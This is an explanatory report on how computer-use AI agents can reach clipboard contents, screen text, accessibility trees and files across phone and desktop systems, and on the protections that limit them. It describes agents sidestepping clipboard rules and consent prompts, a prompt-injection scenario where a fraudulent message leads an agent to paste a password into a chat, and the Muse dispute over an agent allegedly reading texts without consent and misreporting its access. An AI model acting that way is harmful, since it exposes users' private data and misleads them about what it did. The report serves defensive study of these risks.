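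Apple doesn't seem to have turned the alert on. Developers quoted on Michael Tsai's blog found it missing from macOS 26 unless they enabled a hidden preview setting, and it was still only a preview in March 2026. One of them, Gui Rambo, found that the setting also moved an app's menus into a separate system process. Apple presumably moved them so that an app couldn't fake a click on its own "Paste" command.

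A reader later commented that Apple, in its notes for the second beta of macOS 27.2, described the preview setting as obsolete and without effect. Apple released the finished version on 26 October (Mendes, 2026, *macOS 27.2 Golden Gate now available, here's everything new*). It isn't clear whether Apple has abandoned the alert or is preparing another version. Its developer documentation still describes the per-app setting.

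Apple did ship a different warning in macOS 26.4, against scams that persuade people to paste harmful commands into Terminal, the Mac's command-line app. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* explains that it appears only under three conditions:

- The text comes from an app such as a browser or a messaging app.
- The user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days.
- The Mac has no common developer tools.

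This warning protects the user from the pasted text but doesn't stop apps from reading the pasteboard. An agent that typed the same command wouldn't be pasting, so the warning probably wouldn't appear.

### How an agent gets copied text

Suppose an Android agent runs as an accessibility service while the user works in other apps. The agent doesn't have focus and isn't the keyboard, so it gets nothing when it requests the clipboard. But it can open a notes app, hold down on an empty page and tap "Paste". Android gives the text to the notes app because that app has focus, and the agent reads the text on the screen. If Android displays a notice, the notice names the notes app, not the agent.

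The agent could also tap its own icon. Its app would then have focus and could read the clipboard directly, though the notice would show the agent's name. If the user has made the agent the default keyboard, perhaps so that it can enter text, it could read the clipboard without opening anything.

An agent that runs as an ordinary iPhone app can't tap in other apps, so it can only paste into itself. The iOS rule holds there, because the user has to paste or answer the prompt. An agent that operates the iPhone from a Mac can choose "Paste" from the menu over a text field, one of the actions that iOS treats as a sign of intent. Apple's documentation doesn't specify whether taps from its testing tools count. If they don't, the agent can probably answer the prompt itself, as it can answer other system alerts. It would need to tap the button labeled "Allow Paste", according to *How to add Paste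 button in UIMenu*, a question on Apple's developer forum.

The iOS rule therefore shares the weakness of the consent mechanisms that Jang and colleagues bypassed. Arroz called Apple's planned Mac alert "incredibly hard to get right" because the system has no straightforward way to detect whether a paste is legitimate. A commenter on Michael Tsai's blog post *Extra iOS 16 Paste Prompts* pointed out that iOS draws its prompt outside the requesting app, so the app can't normally fake a tap on it. The commenter thought accessibility or testing tools still could.

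On Android 13 or later, the agent may be able to read copied text without pasting it, by taking a screenshot while the preview of the text is visible. Google's guidance on secure clipboard handling warns about malicious apps that take screenshots or record the screen in the background. The sensitive flag hides the text in the preview, but only if the source app has set it. A password manager can flag every password it copies, but a chat app can't easily detect that a copied message contains a door code.

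The agent can also retype text that is on the screen, as it did with the login code, and no clipboard rules apply when it does. The clipboard is mainly useful to the agent when the user copied something earlier and has since left that screen, or when an app hides text but offers a "Copy" button for it.

The text may come from another device. Apple's general pasteboard automatically passes its contents to nearby devices on the same iCloud account. If someone copies a password on an iPhone, an agent on their Mac may be able to display it by pressing Command-V in a text editor. The iPhone app's developer can prevent this by restricting the copied item to the iPhone.

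### A password from a password manager

Suppose a user asks an agent on an Android phone to sign in to a shopping app, and the password is in a password manager the user has just unlocked.

1. The password manager displays bullets in place of the password. Masking helps at this step, because the agent's screenshot contains only the bullets.
2. The agent taps "Copy", and Android displays its preview. If the manager has set the sensitive flag, the preview hides the password. Otherwise the next screenshot may contain it.
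3. The agent opens the shopping app and pastes the password into the sign-in form. Android allows this because the shopping app has focus, and the form displays bullets again.
4. The password remains on the clipboard until something replaces it or Android clears it.
5. A fraudulent message in the shopping app now tells the agent to "verify" the account by pasting the password into a chat. If the agent obeys, the chat's text field displays the password in full. The flag no longer helps, because it hides text only until someone pastes it.

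Not every password manager was ready for step 2 when Android 13 came out. In *Android 13 clipboard preview shows passwords on screen*, LatteCoffee told 1Password's makers that version 7 of their app exposed passwords in the preview. The company replied that version 8 set the flag.

Up to step 3, the clipboard is safer than retyping because the agent has put the password where it belongs without exposing it to the model. If the agent had instead pressed the manager's "Reveal" button and typed the password, the password would have entered the model's context and perhaps gone to a remote server. Clearing the clipboard wouldn't remove it from either place.

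Expiry could help between steps 4 and 5, but an hour gives an agent time for 180 actions at 20 seconds each, the slow pace assumed earlier for reading a chat history. Opening a chat app, choosing a conversation, holding down on the text field and tapping "Paste" takes four actions, or 80 seconds.

A password manager can try to clear the clipboard sooner, but Android's rules can prevent this. *Android version limitations for copyPan*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com, describes a function that copies a card number and schedules its removal after three minutes. On Android 13 and later, the removal works only if the app that copied the number is in focus. Otherwise the number stays until Android clears it, within about an hour. In the example, the agent has moved on to the shopping app, so the manager's early clearing would probably fail too, blocked by the same rule that keeps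 background apps from reading the password. Even if the removal worked, the agent would have time for nine steps in those three minutes.

On iPhones, developers can attach an expiry time to the copied item, and the system removes it without the app's help, so the limit can be much shorter. But a 30-second limit might also stop a slow agent from completing the sign-in, since the item expires regardless of where the agent would paste it.

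It would be better to keep the password off the clipboard. TechSpot's *How to stop Android 13 from revealing your passwords* recommends autofill for apps that don't mark sensitive text. The password manager then enters the password directly into the form, leaving nothing for the agent to paste elsewhere. If the agent has to use the clipboard, it can replace the password by copying harmless text afterwards, because Android's clipboard holds only one item at a time.

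### What the rules add against an agent

Clipboard rules still restrict ordinary apps. A game on a current Android phone can't monitor the clipboard from the background, and on an iPhone it can't read text copied from another app unless the user pastes it or gives permission. The same rules provide less protection against a computer-use agent that reads the screen and injects input.

| Rule | What it adds against an agent | Verdict |
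|---|---|---|
| Only the focused app or default keyboard can read (Android 10) | The agent usually has to open an app to get copied text | Sidestepped |
| Notice of access (Android 12) | The user may see a message, but it can name the wrong app | Sidestepped |
| Sensitive flag (Android 13) | The preview hides the text | Depends on the app opting in |
| Automatic clearing (Android 13) | The agent can't paste the text after about an hour | Holds once the text is gone |
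| Paste prompt (iOS 16), agent running on the iPhone | The agent can't read another app's text without the user's approval | Depends on the user's consent |
| Paste prompt (iOS 16), agent operating the iPhone from a Mac | The agent may have to tap one more button | Sidestepped |

The restriction on background reading is probably the most useful of these. Without it, an agent's app could silently record everything the user copied, even while the agent had no task. The restriction forces an agent that isn't the keyboard to switch apps to read the clipboard, which the user can notice if they are looking at the phone.

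## Secure text fields and screens closed to capture

A few protections change what a screenshot or the accessibility tree contains, or what injected input can do. Masking, for example, hides a pasted password from an agent's screenshots. These protections are more likely to stop a computer-use agent than file permissions and clipboard rules, which change none of these things. But each covers only part of what an agent can see or do.

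### Password fields

When a developer marks a text field as a password field, the system draws a bullet for each character. The app keeps the real text because it has to send the password to the server. On Android, the accessibility tree identifies the field as a password field and normally reports only what the screen displays, so a screen reader doesn't speak the password.

This protection fails whenever the screen displays a real character, as in the attack by Kalysch and colleagues on newly typed characters. Developers can prevent this by masking even the newest character. *Lock the Door But Keep the Window Open* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banking app Varo does so. On Varo's website, however, a script reveals the last character typed, so an accessibility service can still reconstruct the password.

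Many sign-in forms also have an eye icon that reveals the password. If a password manager has filled in the form, an agent may need only one tap to read a password that nobody gave it. Developers could keep the icon but have it erase any password that the user didn't type.

Masking hides the characters in a secure text field, but an agent can still type there as a person would. If the user gives it a 14-character password, the agent taps the field, types the password and sees 14 bullets. It can count the characters but can't check them, so it will discover a typo only when the sign-in fails.

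The same is true on a page for changing a password. An agent following an attacker's instructions could type a new password the attacker chose, and the bullets would hide it from the user. Asking for the old password first is a better defence, as long as the agent doesn't know it.

### Secure keyboard entry

macOS also protects the keystrokes themselves. With the user's consent, a program can normally listen to everything typed on a Mac, which is how some shortcut tools work. When the user clicks in a standard password field, macOS turns on secure keyboard entry, and keystrokes then reach only the app that has focus. Terminal offers the same mode as a menu option for people who type passwords on the command line.

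When an agent hands control back to the user for a sign-in, secure keyboard entry stops the agent from recording the keystrokes, and the agent's screenshots show bullets in place of the password. But the mode generally doesn't stop the agent from typing a password itself, because Apple designed it to block keyloggers, programs that record what a person types.

iPhones take a related precaution. In a password field, iOS replaces any third-party keyboard with Apple's own, so the company that made the other keyboard doesn't receive the password.

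### Protecting more than a text field

An app can't mask an appointment or a bank balance as it would a password, because the user has to be able to read it. Developers can instead hide a whole window, or one element in it, from other software.

| Protection | Hides content from screenshots? | Hides it from the accessibility tree? | Blocks injected input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked password field | Yes | Usually | No |
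| macOS secure keyboard entry | No | No | Generally not |
| Android secure window | Yes | Not from accessibility services | No |
| Android sensitive view | No | Yes, except from declared accessibility tools | Yes for accessibility services, with the same exception |
| Screenshot blocking on iOS | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Windows content protection | Yes | Probably not | No |

### Secure windows and sensitive views on Android

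An Android developer makes a window secure by setting the flag FLAG_SECURE. Android then blocks screenshots of the window and keeps it off non-secure displays, such as a television the user is casting to. Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* recommends the flag for banking apps, password managers and similar apps.

The flag applies to one window, and an app may have several. CommonsWare's *PSA* (2016) reported that dialogs and toasts (short pop-up messages) didn't inherit the flag from the screen that opened them, so their contents could appear in screenshots, recordings and the Assist API, through which Android passes screen content to an assistant. Android may have changed this since 2016, but a developer should still check every dialog that repeats something sensitive, such as "Send €400 to Sam?"

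A secure window hides pixels, but an accessibility service can read the same text from the accessibility tree. *Android 14 security feature aims to block malware from stealing 2FA codes* (Rahman, 2026) describes a test that evidently predates Android 14's release in 2023. Rahman built a mock authenticator app that displayed a login code without protection, with FLAG_SECURE, and with an early version of the sensitive-view flag. The accessibility service read the code in the first two cases, but the sensitive-view flag blocked it.

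According to Microsoft's copy of Android's documentation, *View.AccessibilityDataSensitiveYes Field*, the sensitive-view flag (now named accessibilityDataSensitive) restricts taps as well as reading. An agent's accessibility service therefore couldn't use the accessibility tree to press a "Transfer" button marked with this flag.

But the sensitive-view flag doesn't turn the window black, so the marked text should still be legible in any screenshot the service takes. A developer who wants to hide the cardiology appointment from both kinds of agent therefore needs both flags:

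| The health app uses | Agent that takes screenshots | Agent that reads the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Neither flag | Reads the appointment | Reads the appointment |
| Secure window only | Gets a black image | Reads the appointment |
| Sensitive view only | Reads the appointment | Gets no text |
| Both flags | Gets a black image | Gets no text |

The table applies to an accessibility service that Android doesn't regard as an accessibility tool. An agent with a debugging connection has the same exemption as accessibility tools, so it could read the appointment from the tree even with both flags set.

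Screen readers are exempt too, so the restriction doesn't affect the people who depend on them. Rahman argued that to get into the Play Store, malware falsely declared as an accessibility tool would need convincing features for disabled people, and would then have trouble attracting anyone else. If an app uses the accessibility service without claiming to be an accessibility tool, its developer has to tell Google in a separate declaration why the app needs the service and whether it collects or shares personal data.

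Manuel and Clifford recommend the sensitive-view flag, or the tapjacking protection that includes it, for sign-in pages, payment screens and other screens that show personal or financial data. They quote an engineer at Revolut, a financial company, who welcomed the flag because Revolut had built its own defence against malware that uses accessibility services. Smaller developers are less likely to have had the means to build one.

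### iPhones and Windows

For a long time, iOS had no documented equivalent of the secure window. It could notify an app that a recording was running or that the user had just taken a screenshot, but by then it was too late to keep anything out of the screenshot. However, iOS leaves the contents of password fields out of screenshots, and some developers found that they could hide other content by placing it inside such a field. Apple never presented this as a general privacy feature, so an iOS update could remove the protection from apps that rely on it.

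On iPhones, screenshot blocking matters mainly against Siri, screen broadcasts and agents that operate the phone from a Mac. The Mac-based agents can also read the interface as text, which blocking screenshots probably doesn't prevent.

Windows lets an app exclude its window from captured images, as streaming services do to stop people copying films. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) quotes Microsoft's assurance that content protected this way "won't show up in Recall or any other screenshot application". This protection covers pixels, but Windows programs also expose an accessibility tree, and an agent that reads it should still get the text.

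### Protected in the app, exposed on the website

Many companies offer the same account through an app and a website. Xu and colleagues investigated whether information that a company hides from accessibility services in its Android app is also hidden on its website when the user opens it on the same phone. They assumed the user had already given a malicious app accessibility access. A legitimate agent that runs as an accessibility service has the same access.

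The study covered 294 popular finance, shopping and transportation services in the United States. Software called SOMBRA checked each app's account page on a phone running Android 14 for text the developer had hidden from accessibility services, and searched the service's website for the matching elements.

Only 29 of the 294 apps (9.9%) hid anything. Together they protected 256 views, using the sensitive-view flag, password masking or code that changes what the app reports to accessibility services. The matching websites exposed 241 elements in Chrome, 244 in Brave, 251 in Edge and 402 in Firefox. Several elements on a website can correspond to one view in the app, so these counts don't show what share of the protected views each browser leaked. Firefox's count is higher because it builds the accessibility tree differently.

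Of the 241 elements exposed in Chrome, 83 contained account or credit card information, 40 contained addresses or contact details, 29 contained keys or identifiers, and 18 were password fields. For example, an ordinary accessibility service could read the user's full bank account number on Klarna's website but received no text for it in the Klarna shopping app.

Web developers have no equivalent of the sensitive-view flag. They can hide an element from every accessibility service, but that includes the screen readers blind customers use. Xu and colleagues found this protection on only 12 of the 256 views. For another 48, the website supplied an alternative label, such as "password", for screen readers to announce, but the browsers still put the real text in the tree. The remaining 196 had no protection on the website.

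In the study, 138 apps contained WebViews, which display web pages inside an app, and none of the content in those WebViews had accessibility protection. An app that shows a customer's bank statement as a web page therefore can't rely on the sensitive-view flag to hide the balance.

Xu and colleagues reported their findings to all four browser teams. Firefox and Edge acknowledged the exposure, but the paper mentions no confirmation from Chrome or Brave. The researchers recommend that companies remove sensitive content from their websites and send users to the app until web standards offer finer control. This would protect the data but inconvenience anyone who can't or doesn't want to install the app.

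The study is good evidence that a protection can fail when the same data is available elsewhere, but weaker evidence of how many developers use such protections. The researchers couldn't get accounts for 41 services, so they examined only those services' sign-in pages. SOMBRA also ignored apps that replace sensitive text with a fixed phrase, such as "user balance". The true share in 2025 was therefore probably above 9.9%, and it may have grown since.

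If the user is signed in to Klarna in both the app and the browser, an agent that can't read the account number in the app can open the website and read it there. It can do this without intending to bypass anything, because trying the website is a reasonable next step when an app appears not to show the information.

### Signal and Microsoft Recall

Signal has tried to block AI from capturing its screens on several systems, starting with Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds and stores them in a searchable database. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, withdrew it after a public outcry, and later brought it back with changes.

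Recall is a particular problem for Signal because people can set their messages to disappear. Recall extracts text from its screenshots and may keep it after the original message is gone (Pogorelec, 2026, *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*).

In May 2025, Signal introduced a "Screen security" setting for Windows and turned it on by default on Windows 11. It uses the Windows content protection described above, so a screenshot of Signal shows nothing. According to jlund, Microsoft had launched Recall without detailed settings for app developers to protect their users' privacy, although Recall excluded private browsing windows by default. Signal had to block every screenshot to block Recall's.

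According to the post, some screen readers and magnifiers may not work correctly with the setting on. Signal therefore made the setting easy to turn off, but shows a warning first to prevent people from doing so by accident.

### Siri AI and Gemini

On 20 November 2026, Signal announced similar measures against the assistants built into phones. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), objected that these assistants capture messages from the screen and make them available to a local database or a remote server, where Signal can no longer protect them.

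On iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots by default through a setting called "Block Siri AI". *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) notes that the setting also blocks the thumbnails that appear when the user switches apps. Users can turn the protection off or, according to Levytam's *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default* (2026), pause it for 10 minutes. When Pogorelec took a screenshot in Signal, the image showed only the app's logo on a white background. This confirms that Signal blocks ordinary screenshots, but doesn't directly test what Siri AI receives.

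On Android, Signal turns on Screen security only when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. The setting then blocks all screenshots in Signal until the user turns it off. Blocking screenshots from the start would have been a problem because, on many manufacturers' versions of Android, Signal can't reliably detect when the user tries to take one. So Signal couldn't explain why the attempt failed, and the user might think the phone was broken.

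When the setting comes on, Signal shows a prompt that lets users turn it off. If they do, the prompt won't reappear for 90 days. People who don't want to depend on Signal's detection can turn on Screen security beforehand.

In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, a post for the digital-rights organisation Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Klosowski (2026) called the update "a useful new barrier" and welcomed the fact that users only need to update the app. Having the protection on by default matters because few people would look for a setting to block a form of capture they don't know about.

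### What Signal's block leaves open

Whittaker called the remedy incomplete and noted that an AI agent might instead get content through the file system. On a phone, storage containers keep ordinary apps out of Signal's files, so this concern applies mainly to assistants built into the operating system and to agents on computers.

The block doesn't cover Android phones on which Signal can't detect the assistant. It doesn't cover Macs either, because Signal has found no documented way to reliably block screenshots there. macOS protects only against continuous recording, but most agents take individual screenshots.

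Signal advises Mac users to add the app to the Excluded Apps list in the Siri settings of macOS 27. Apple added the same list to iPhones in iOS 27.2. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), the list controls which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access, and it also turns off Siri's awareness of the screen in excluded apps. A user who excludes Signal therefore can't ask Siri about a message on the screen.

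Excluded Apps restricts Apple's assistant but not other companies' agents. Muse, which read Signal messages on a Mac in the Reuters tests, used accessibility and screenshot access that the user had granted separately. Neither the exclusion list nor Signal's new settings would have blocked that access. On Android, Signal's Screen security works by blocking screenshots, so a third-party agent with an accessibility service could still read Signal's text from the accessibility tree unless Signal also marks its messages as sensitive views.

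Whittaker also wants tools against third-party agents. She objects that many of them use accessibility settings, which exist to help people use their apps, as a "skeleton key".

Another gap is that users can block capture only on their own devices. A message appears on the screen of everyone in the conversation, and one unprotected device is enough to expose it. If, for illustration, each device in a group of ten independently had a 90% chance of blocking capture, the chance of all ten blocking it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

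### Signal's requests to Apple, Google and Microsoft

Whittaker asked the three companies to give developers a simple, documented way to keep AI out of their apps without damaging the apps' normal functions. It should cover notifications, files and programming interfaces as well as the screen. She also asked the companies to document how their agents access and process data. Signal's developers had spent months investigating what happens to their app's content on Android and iOS.

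She rejected confidential computing as a complete solution. This technique processes data on a server in a sealed environment that the server's operator can't inspect. It can limit who sees a message after capture, but Signal wants to prevent the capture, and the operating system's maker still decides what privacy guarantees to offer.

When the news site The Record asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for comment, Apple did not immediately respond and the other two declined, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*. Whittaker nevertheless wrote that she was "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple were discussing the problem with Signal.

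Apple had already met part of a similar demand. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed Excluded Apps as something the EFF had campaigned for. But the feature lets only users choose which apps to exclude, while Signal wants developers to have that choice too. Gemini users have less control because they can turn off its automatic screen reading only for all apps at once, and Gemini can still read the screen when they ask about it.

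### The cost of blocking capture

People have legitimate reasons to take screenshots, such as saving an address from a chat, keeping evidence of a threat, or showing a support worker an error message. A secure window blocks these screenshots along with the agent's, because the flag applies regardless of why the screenshot is taken. If Signal also applies its iOS default in the EU, where Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones, users there lose screenshots without any benefit, because they don't have the assistant the default is meant to block.

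Some of these methods hinder disabled people more than others. Windows content protection can interfere with magnifiers and some screen readers, and hiding an element on a website removes it from every screen reader. Android's sensitive-view flag is better designed for accessibility because it gives declared accessibility tools access. But it still blocks a general-purpose AI agent that a blind person uses to operate the phone, since Google doesn't count assistants as accessibility tools.

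These protections also hinder tasks that the user wants done. An agent asked to find an address in a Signal chat can't do so if it sees only a logo. A sensitive-view flag is less disruptive because a developer can apply it to an account number or a "Transfer" button and leave the rest of the app usable. But the developer has to find every place where the number appears, and also needs a secure window to hide it from screenshots.

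The larger weakness is that most of these protections depend on each app opting in. Signal has the expertise and a strong reason to investigate what an assistant can read, but the developer of a small health app may have neither, even though its users' data is just as sensitive. The study by Xu and colleagues suggests that even popular financial and shopping apps often leave the protections off.

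Operating systems could instead block capture by default and let apps opt out. This would protect neglected apps, but it would disable screenshots and agents almost everywhere until developers opted out. Some companies might keep the block for commercial reasons, such as a shop that wants to stop agents from comparing its prices with a competitor's.

A per-app user setting like Excluded Apps avoids much of this. It works even if the developer does nothing, and users can block an agent from a banking app while allowing it into a shopping app. To work against agents such as Muse, the setting would have to apply to other companies' software and cover both screenshots and the accessibility tree.

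## macOS privacy consents for accessibility and screen recording

In November 2026 Apple began testing a Mac setting that lets users allow another company's agent to control one app and keep it out of another. The setting is part of TCC (Transparency, Consent and Control), the macOS system that asks users for privacy consent and records their answers.

An agent on a Mac can't see other apps' windows or press their buttons until the user consents. After that, it has so far been able to do both in every app.

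### How macOS decides on a request

9to5Mac describes TCC as the part of the system that lets users allow, limit or deny an app's access to sensitive data and to devices such as the camera. Since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, Apple has also required apps to get consent before opening certain files.

Suppose an agent wants to press "Reply" in Mail, Apple's email app.

1. The agent's process asks macOS to press the button.
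2. macOS works out which app is responsible for that process. If an app starts a helper program, macOS usually treats the app as responsible for what the helper does.
3. macOS looks up the user's decision about that app. The record identifies the app by its code signature, so another program can't get the same access by copying its name.
4. If the user has agreed, macOS presses the button. Otherwise it refuses, and it may show a dialog that directs the user to System Settings.

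When an agent runs in Terminal, macOS usually treats Terminal as the responsible app, so the user has to give consent to Terminal. Any other script the user starts there, including one copied from a website, then has the same access.

macOS stores the decisions in databases. One covers the whole Mac and includes the decisions about controlling other apps and recording the screen. Each user also has a database for matters such as contacts. A program that could edit these records could approve itself, and before macOS 27 this was possible for the user's database if the program had access to the whole disk. A post quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that Apple has since moved that database to a place such programs can't modify.

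### What each consent allows

Five of the consents matter most for agents.

| Consent | What an app can do with it | How far one consent has reached |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Read other apps' accessibility trees, press their buttons, inject clicks and keystrokes | Every app |
| Screen Recording | Take images of other apps' windows | Every app |
| Input Monitoring | Detect what the user types in other apps | Every app, except during secure keyboard entry |
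| Automation | Send commands to an app that supports scripting | One named app |
| Full Disk Access | Open protected files, such as stored emails and messages | Nearly the whole disk |

An agent that reads the accessibility tree needs only the Accessibility consent. An agent that works from screenshots needs Screen Recording to see the apps and Accessibility to click in them. Neither kind needs Input Monitoring or Full Disk Access to operate apps, though an agent's developer may request them for other features.

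Isolation on a Mac depends on whether the user grants Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions. If the user refuses both, an agent limited to the screen and injected input can do almost nothing in other apps. Once the user agrees, macOS does not restrict the agent to the app the user had in mind.

The Automation permission shows that a narrower design is possible. A program needs 30 consents to script 30 apps, and each prompt names the app to be scripted. A single Accessibility consent covers all apps, including any the user installs later.

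Apple has offered a narrower form of screen recording since macOS 14 (2023). Previously, someone who wanted to show a presentation in a video call had to let the conferencing app record the full screen. In material quoted by Tsai (2023), Apple described a new system-drawn window picker that lets the user select what to share. This suits a video call better than an agent, which may need to see a window the user didn't think to select.

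Apple lets an organisation set an app's default permissions, including Accessibility, on devices it manages and request them all in one prompt. The prompt names the organisation and the app and gives the organisation's reason. If an employee selects "Allow", the defaults apply and no further prompts appear. This saves time, but an employee who wants an agent to fill in expense forms may pay little attention to its ability to read their other apps.

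### Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access lets a program open files directly, without going through the screen. The program can read a whole message history, which an agent limited to screenshots would have to scroll through. It can also read data that screenshots don't expose, such as the stored login data that keeps a browser signed in to websites. Apple now warns that an app with this access can "Browse As You on Websites".

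macOS has become stricter about file access for apps without Full Disk Access. In macOS 14, an app that tried to read another app's data triggered a prompt, and the permission lasted until the app closed. Apps with Full Disk Access skipped the prompt, according to WWDC Notes' *What's new in privacy*. macOS 27 no longer prompts. It denies access to other developers' app containers by default, and users can change this in Settings, according to Apple's release notes, quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026).

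The stricter file rules don't affect an agent that reads the screen.

### From Apple's October warning to macOS 27.3

*Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) reproduces a notice that Apple posted for developers on 2 October 2026. Apple wrote that Full Disk Access existed so that backup apps could work, and that some developers were using it to expose files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Apple said this could also compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with, and that granting the access would in future require "very explicit user action".

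The notice cited AI agents as a reason for acting now, since the risks would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. Apple didn't name any company, but Gruber thought it was clearly responding to Muse and similar products, including Grok Bot and Claude.

Later that month, Apple released macOS 27.2, which has a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access". Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes a 9to5Mac report that includes Apple's description of what the switch allows. The list includes sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard and recording the screen, and it ends with "control any app on your Mac, and more". This description is much franker than the word "accessibility", but the user must still allow everything or nothing.

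On 16 November, with the second beta of macOS 27.3, Apple announced that it was splitting the Accessibility switch in two. "Accessibility" is now for assistive technology, such as screen readers and voice control. "System & App Protection Override" is for other programs that control apps, including most agents.

Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* describes what happens when a user adds an agent under the second setting:

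1. The user clicks "Choose Apps" and selects the apps the agent may control.
2. For each one, the user picks "Ask First" or "At Any Time". With "Ask First", the agent needs permission before it controls that app.
3. If the user would rather give the agent everything, they click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
4. They then have to confirm five abilities one by one, the last of which is "Monitor Everything You Do".
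5. Finally, they approve the override and enter their password.

Full Disk Access works similarly, with folders in place of apps and three abilities to confirm. Giving an agent unlimited access of both kinds therefore takes eight confirmations plus the final approvals. The password matters because an agent that already controls the Mac could perhaps click "OK" eight times, but it can't type a password it doesn't know.

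The beta also displays a blue indicator in the menu bar when one app controls another through the override. The user can see from this that an agent is at work, but not what the agent has read or where it has sent that data.

Some apps can avoid the new steps. Developers of backup software and assistive technology can apply for an entitlement that preserves the old behaviour for new installations. Known apps keep the old behaviour for now without the entitlement, according to *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

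All permissions users granted earlier also remain in effect. This avoids breaking tools people rely on, but it doesn't help the users Apple was worried about in October. If someone gave an agent full control in September without understanding what that meant, the agent will keep that control after the update unless they remove the agent from the list and add it again.

### Private Folders and what Apple has released

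In *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026), the developer Michael Tsai objected that apps in the second beta couldn't request particular folders or find out which ones they had received. Developers had to write instructions for System Settings and hope that users followed them. Tsai also wanted a read-only option, so that an app that only needs to read emails wouldn't have to request permission to delete them.

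Apple addressed part of this in the third macOS 27.3 beta in early December. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that a feature called Private Folders lets apps request access to specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. The prompts show how many emails or messages the app could access, according to *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026).

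Showing the number of messages in the prompt seems to be an improvement. "Messages" alone is abstract, so a user may agree while thinking of the last few conversations. A prompt that mentions 20,000 messages is harder to misunderstand.

| Version | Status in early December 2026 | Main change for agents |
|---|---|---|
| macOS 27 | Released | Denies access to other developers' app containers by default |
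| macOS 27.2 | Released on 26 October | Describes control of the whole Mac under one switch |
| macOS 27.3, beta 2 | In testing since 16 November | Per-app control, "Ask First", menu-bar indicator |
| macOS 27.3, beta 3 | In testing since early December | Private Folders |

The per-app limits are available only to people who install test versions. The public has been able to install these since at least 19 November, when *Apple Releases Second Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More* (Levytam, 2026) reported the second public beta. Apple may still change the details before the final release, and the beta's wording suggests that it isn't finished. In *System & App Protection Override*, Tsai (2026) found the new settings confusing, partly because the Accessibility page still describes apps that can "control apps as if they were you", which sounds much like the other setting.

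### An agent that can control Mail but not Messages

The 9to5Mac report that Hackett quotes gives the example of an app with access to Mail but not to Messages, Apple's texting app. A user might set up an agent this way on macOS 27.3 to answer routine email, without giving it Full Disk Access.

The limit should stop the agent from using the accessibility tree to open a conversation in Messages, search the history or send a text, all of which the old consent would have allowed. But text from Messages can also appear outside the app.

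The user has Messages open beside Mail, and Sam has just written "Is the cardiologist still on the 14th?" If the agent also has the Screen Recording consent, a screenshot of the whole screen would normally include Sam's question. Apple warns that an app that bypasses the protections can "see every window and app", which implies that an app limited to Mail can't. It isn't clear whether that limit still applies if the user has separately allowed the agent to record the screen.

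Even if Messages is closed, an incoming text may still appear in a notification banner. macOS draws the banner, so excluding Messages from screen capture wouldn't necessarily hide it. A screenshot taken while the banner is visible would show the sender and the beginning of the text. The user can prevent this by turning off notification previews.

Suppose Sam sends the user a PDF of test results, and the user saves it to the Downloads folder. The agent can press Mail's attachment button, choose the PDF and add it to an email. Mail may then show a preview, which the agent can read. The agent can do the same with a chat screenshot that the user has left on the desktop.

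Mail's attachment button opens the standard macOS file chooser. When someone picks a file there, macOS treats the choice as consent and doesn't show another prompt. An agent that controls Mail might be able to make that choice itself, perhaps even for a file in a protected folder. But macOS runs the file chooser partly outside the app that opens it, so Apple may have prevented agents from controlling it. Tsai noted more generally that an app with the full override can get at some protected data indirectly, by controlling other apps.

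| Where the text is | What the agent would need | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Messages window on the screen | Screen Recording | The visible part of the conversation |
| Notification banner | Screen Recording, at the right moment | The sender and the start of a message |
| File saved from a chat | Control of Mail | The contents of that file |
| Messages database | Full Disk Access, unless the file chooser offers a way around it | The stored history |

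The agent could still learn individual facts from Messages if the user displayed or saved them, but it shouldn't be able to search for them. That is probably enough protection for many people, especially if they close Messages while the agent works.

Messages is also a favourable example because Apple has no website where users can read their texts. Many other services have one, so an agent kept out of the WhatsApp app could read the chats in a signed-in browser, much as an agent could read Klarna's account numbers. Letting the agent control the browser is likely to be a common mistake on a computer, since people do so much of their banking, shopping and email in the browser.

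As with Android's Computer Control, a per-app limit doesn't restrict what information the agent transfers between two apps the user has allowed. "Ask First" adds a prompt only about the app.

### The dispute over Muse and the Messages database

A few days before Apple's October notice, Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine *Inc.*, accused Muse of reading his private texts on a Mac and uploading them without permission. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) repeated the accusation on 28 September. Meta denied it, and Mac developers began to examine whether Muse could have done this.

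Heer (2026) reports both accounts in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*. Aten wrote that he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" when he set up Muse, but later found Messages enabled in its settings. According to Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, Muse needs both Full Disk Access from macOS and its own Messages Connector feature to read the database. Meta maintained that Muse hadn't read the messages without the user's consent.

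Muse had instead told Aten that it had read his notifications. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, regards this explanation as a hallucination. An agent's account of its own access is poor evidence in any case, because the model may have no information about which permission the software around it used.

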